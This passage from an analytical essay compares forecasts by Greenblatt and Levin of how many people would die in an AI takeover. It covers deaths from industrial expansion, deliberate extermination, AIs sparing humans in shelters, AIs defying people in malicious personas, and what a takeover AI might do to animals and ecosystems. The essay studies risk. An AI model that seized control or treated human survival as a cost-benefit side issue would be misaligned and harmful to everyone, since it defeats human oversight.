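| A small reason exists and is enough | About 70% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large share of people | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| The AIs actively want people dead or drastically altered, and many die | 8% |
| The same motive leads to extinction | 4% |
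| The takeover itself causes extinction, if industry doesn't | 5% |
| **Extinction from any cause** | **About 25%** |
| **Expected share of people who die** | **About 50%** |

The 70% comes from multiplying 85% by the 80% chance that a small reason is enough, which gives 68%. Greenblatt then allows a 30% chance that the AIs have a much larger reason, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. This lowers his estimate of the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raises the product to 72%. The remaining 28% falls to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

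He doesn't derive the 15% chance that industry kills everyone. Combining it with the 4% and 5% as separate risks gives about 22%, close to his total of 25%. If people don't go extinct, he expects about 35% of them to die, partly because he thinks the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of them. Taking 35% of the remaining 75% adds 26 percentage points, for a total of about 50%.

His definition of death includes unwanted uploading and changing someone into a very different person without their consent. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead in this sense within 300 years.

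The 85% estimate makes the most difference, and Greenblatt says he ran out of time to explain it in detail. A reader on Redwood Research's site put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a small reason exists and is enough from 68% to 12%.

The 85% also includes AIs that keep people alive in return for payment from aliens or other outside agents, so it isn't an estimate of concern alone. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself to give up a ten-billionth of its resources at about 35%. He put the chance of sufficient payment at about 75%, provided the AI cares about such deals and nobody pays more for a different result. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. But he agrees that they are linked, since both depend partly on how common it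 is for powerful minds to care about weaker ones.

Someone who accepts Greenblatt's other figures but doesn't believe in the outside payments should therefore be much less optimistic. If there is a 35% chance that the AI has a small concern of its own, and an 80% chance that such a concern is enough, the chance that it saves people from the AI's industry is only 28%.

### Levin's estimate

John Clark Levin, another writer on AI, published a more sharply divided forecast in 2026. He gave a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction of humanity survives, in zoo-like conditions. He gave an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

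Those three figures don't assume a takeover, so his 29% isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction. Levin says they imply that about 89% of people would die, on average, if a takeover happened. He doesn't show how he gets this, but the result is the same if we assume that the 29% and the 8% are all takeovers, the 63% contains none, and half of humanity dies in the 8%. The average is then (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or about 89%.

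This calculation leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Greenblatt's estimate includes. If a third of Levin's 63% were takeovers of that kind, the average would be 33 ÷ 58, or 57%, close to Greenblatt's 50%. Much of the gap between their estimates may therefore come from how many such takeovers each expects.

Levin thinks people would fight back if an AI began boiling the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares partial extermination to plane crashes that kill a middling share of the passengers, which are a small minority of fatal airliner accidents.

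Resistance matters most before the AI has complete control, because fighting back may be impossible afterward. The plane comparison is also loose, as Levin acknowledges. Nobody in a crash chooses how many passengers to save, whereas an AI might deliberately keep a few million people in shelters and let the rest die.

His last reason bears on the break-even rule, which assumes that an AI compares what it would gain with what it would lose. Levin notes that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. A powerful AI might likewise kill everyone even if doing so damaged its own plans. For example, the results of a physics experiment might upset its whole understanding of the world and set it against people.

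Greenblatt thinks an AI might slightly prefer to keep people alive but never act on that preference. He notes that human organisations are very bad at small, inexpensive tasks unrelated to their main work. An AI could also irrationally spare people out of habit when its goals favoured killing them. But keeping the Earth livable during a huge industrial expansion would take sustained, careful work, so irrationality seems more likely to kill people than to save them.

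### How much of this is judgement?

We can use physics to convert months of delay into lost galaxies fairly well, and the multiplication in Greenblatt's estimate is simple. But the 85%, the 20% and Levin's 29% don't come from any experiment or historical record. Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" and doesn't think moderate disagreement about the results should change what anyone does.

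His own estimates have changed a lot. In the discussion of Soares's post, he lowered his chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to about 20%. In comments on his own post, he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at over 50% in one place and 35% in another. He also raised his estimate that industry would kill most people from about 25% to 35%. Such changes are reasonable on a hard question, but they mean we can learn very little from a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two forecasters.

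The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess."

Christiano believes an AI would probably care a little, but he still worries about the danger. He has put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. In September 2026, he warned of a meaningful risk that people would lose control of AI very soon and permanently. "Most people could die," he said, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

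### Would the concern extend to plants and animals?

Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates count only human deaths. If every person survived in shelters while nearly everything else died, that outcome would count as zero deaths in both forecasts.

The kindness Christiano describes is concern for creatures that want things. It could plausibly cover whales, chimpanzees and perhaps fish. But animals, including people, contain only about 0.4% of the carbon in living things. Trees, fungi and bacteria don't want anything in the ordinary sense, so an AI with this kindness would protect them only if people or other animals needed them.

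One commenter on Greenblatt's post points out that an AI that cared about whales as much as people would have a much harder job, because it would have to look after vast numbers of animals that depend on one another in complicated ways. Greenblatt thinks an AI would more naturally care about what people want. But if he is right that preserving the Earth's environment would take less than a billionth of a patient AI's resources, a weight of one in a million on wild animals would be more than enough, though it is harder to say whether an AI would have any such concern.

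It might also want to improve the animals' lives. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of larvae that eat living hosts from the inside. Many people would eliminate such larvae if they could. An AI that cared about suffering might remove parasites and predators, and the resulting biosphere could contain less suffering than today's but be very unlike it. An AI that counted every animal equally might remake the biosphere to suit nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

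Living things would be safer with an AI that preferred not to interfere with what was already there. A commenter on Soares's post thinks AIs could pick up a similar preference from human culture, in the form of respect for the boundaries of people and possibly animals. Such an AI wouldn't create people or animals if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those that already existed. Leaving a wild animal alone would also require leaving its habitat alone, including the plants.

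People's wishes could also protect the rest of the biosphere. Most people don't want to live in a shelter on a dead planet, so an AI that cared about what they wanted, and not just about keeping them alive, would have a reason to preserve forests and oceans. It would need to care somewhat more, though, because preserving the Earth would delay it longer than building shelters, so an AI that cared only just enough to save people would build the shelters.
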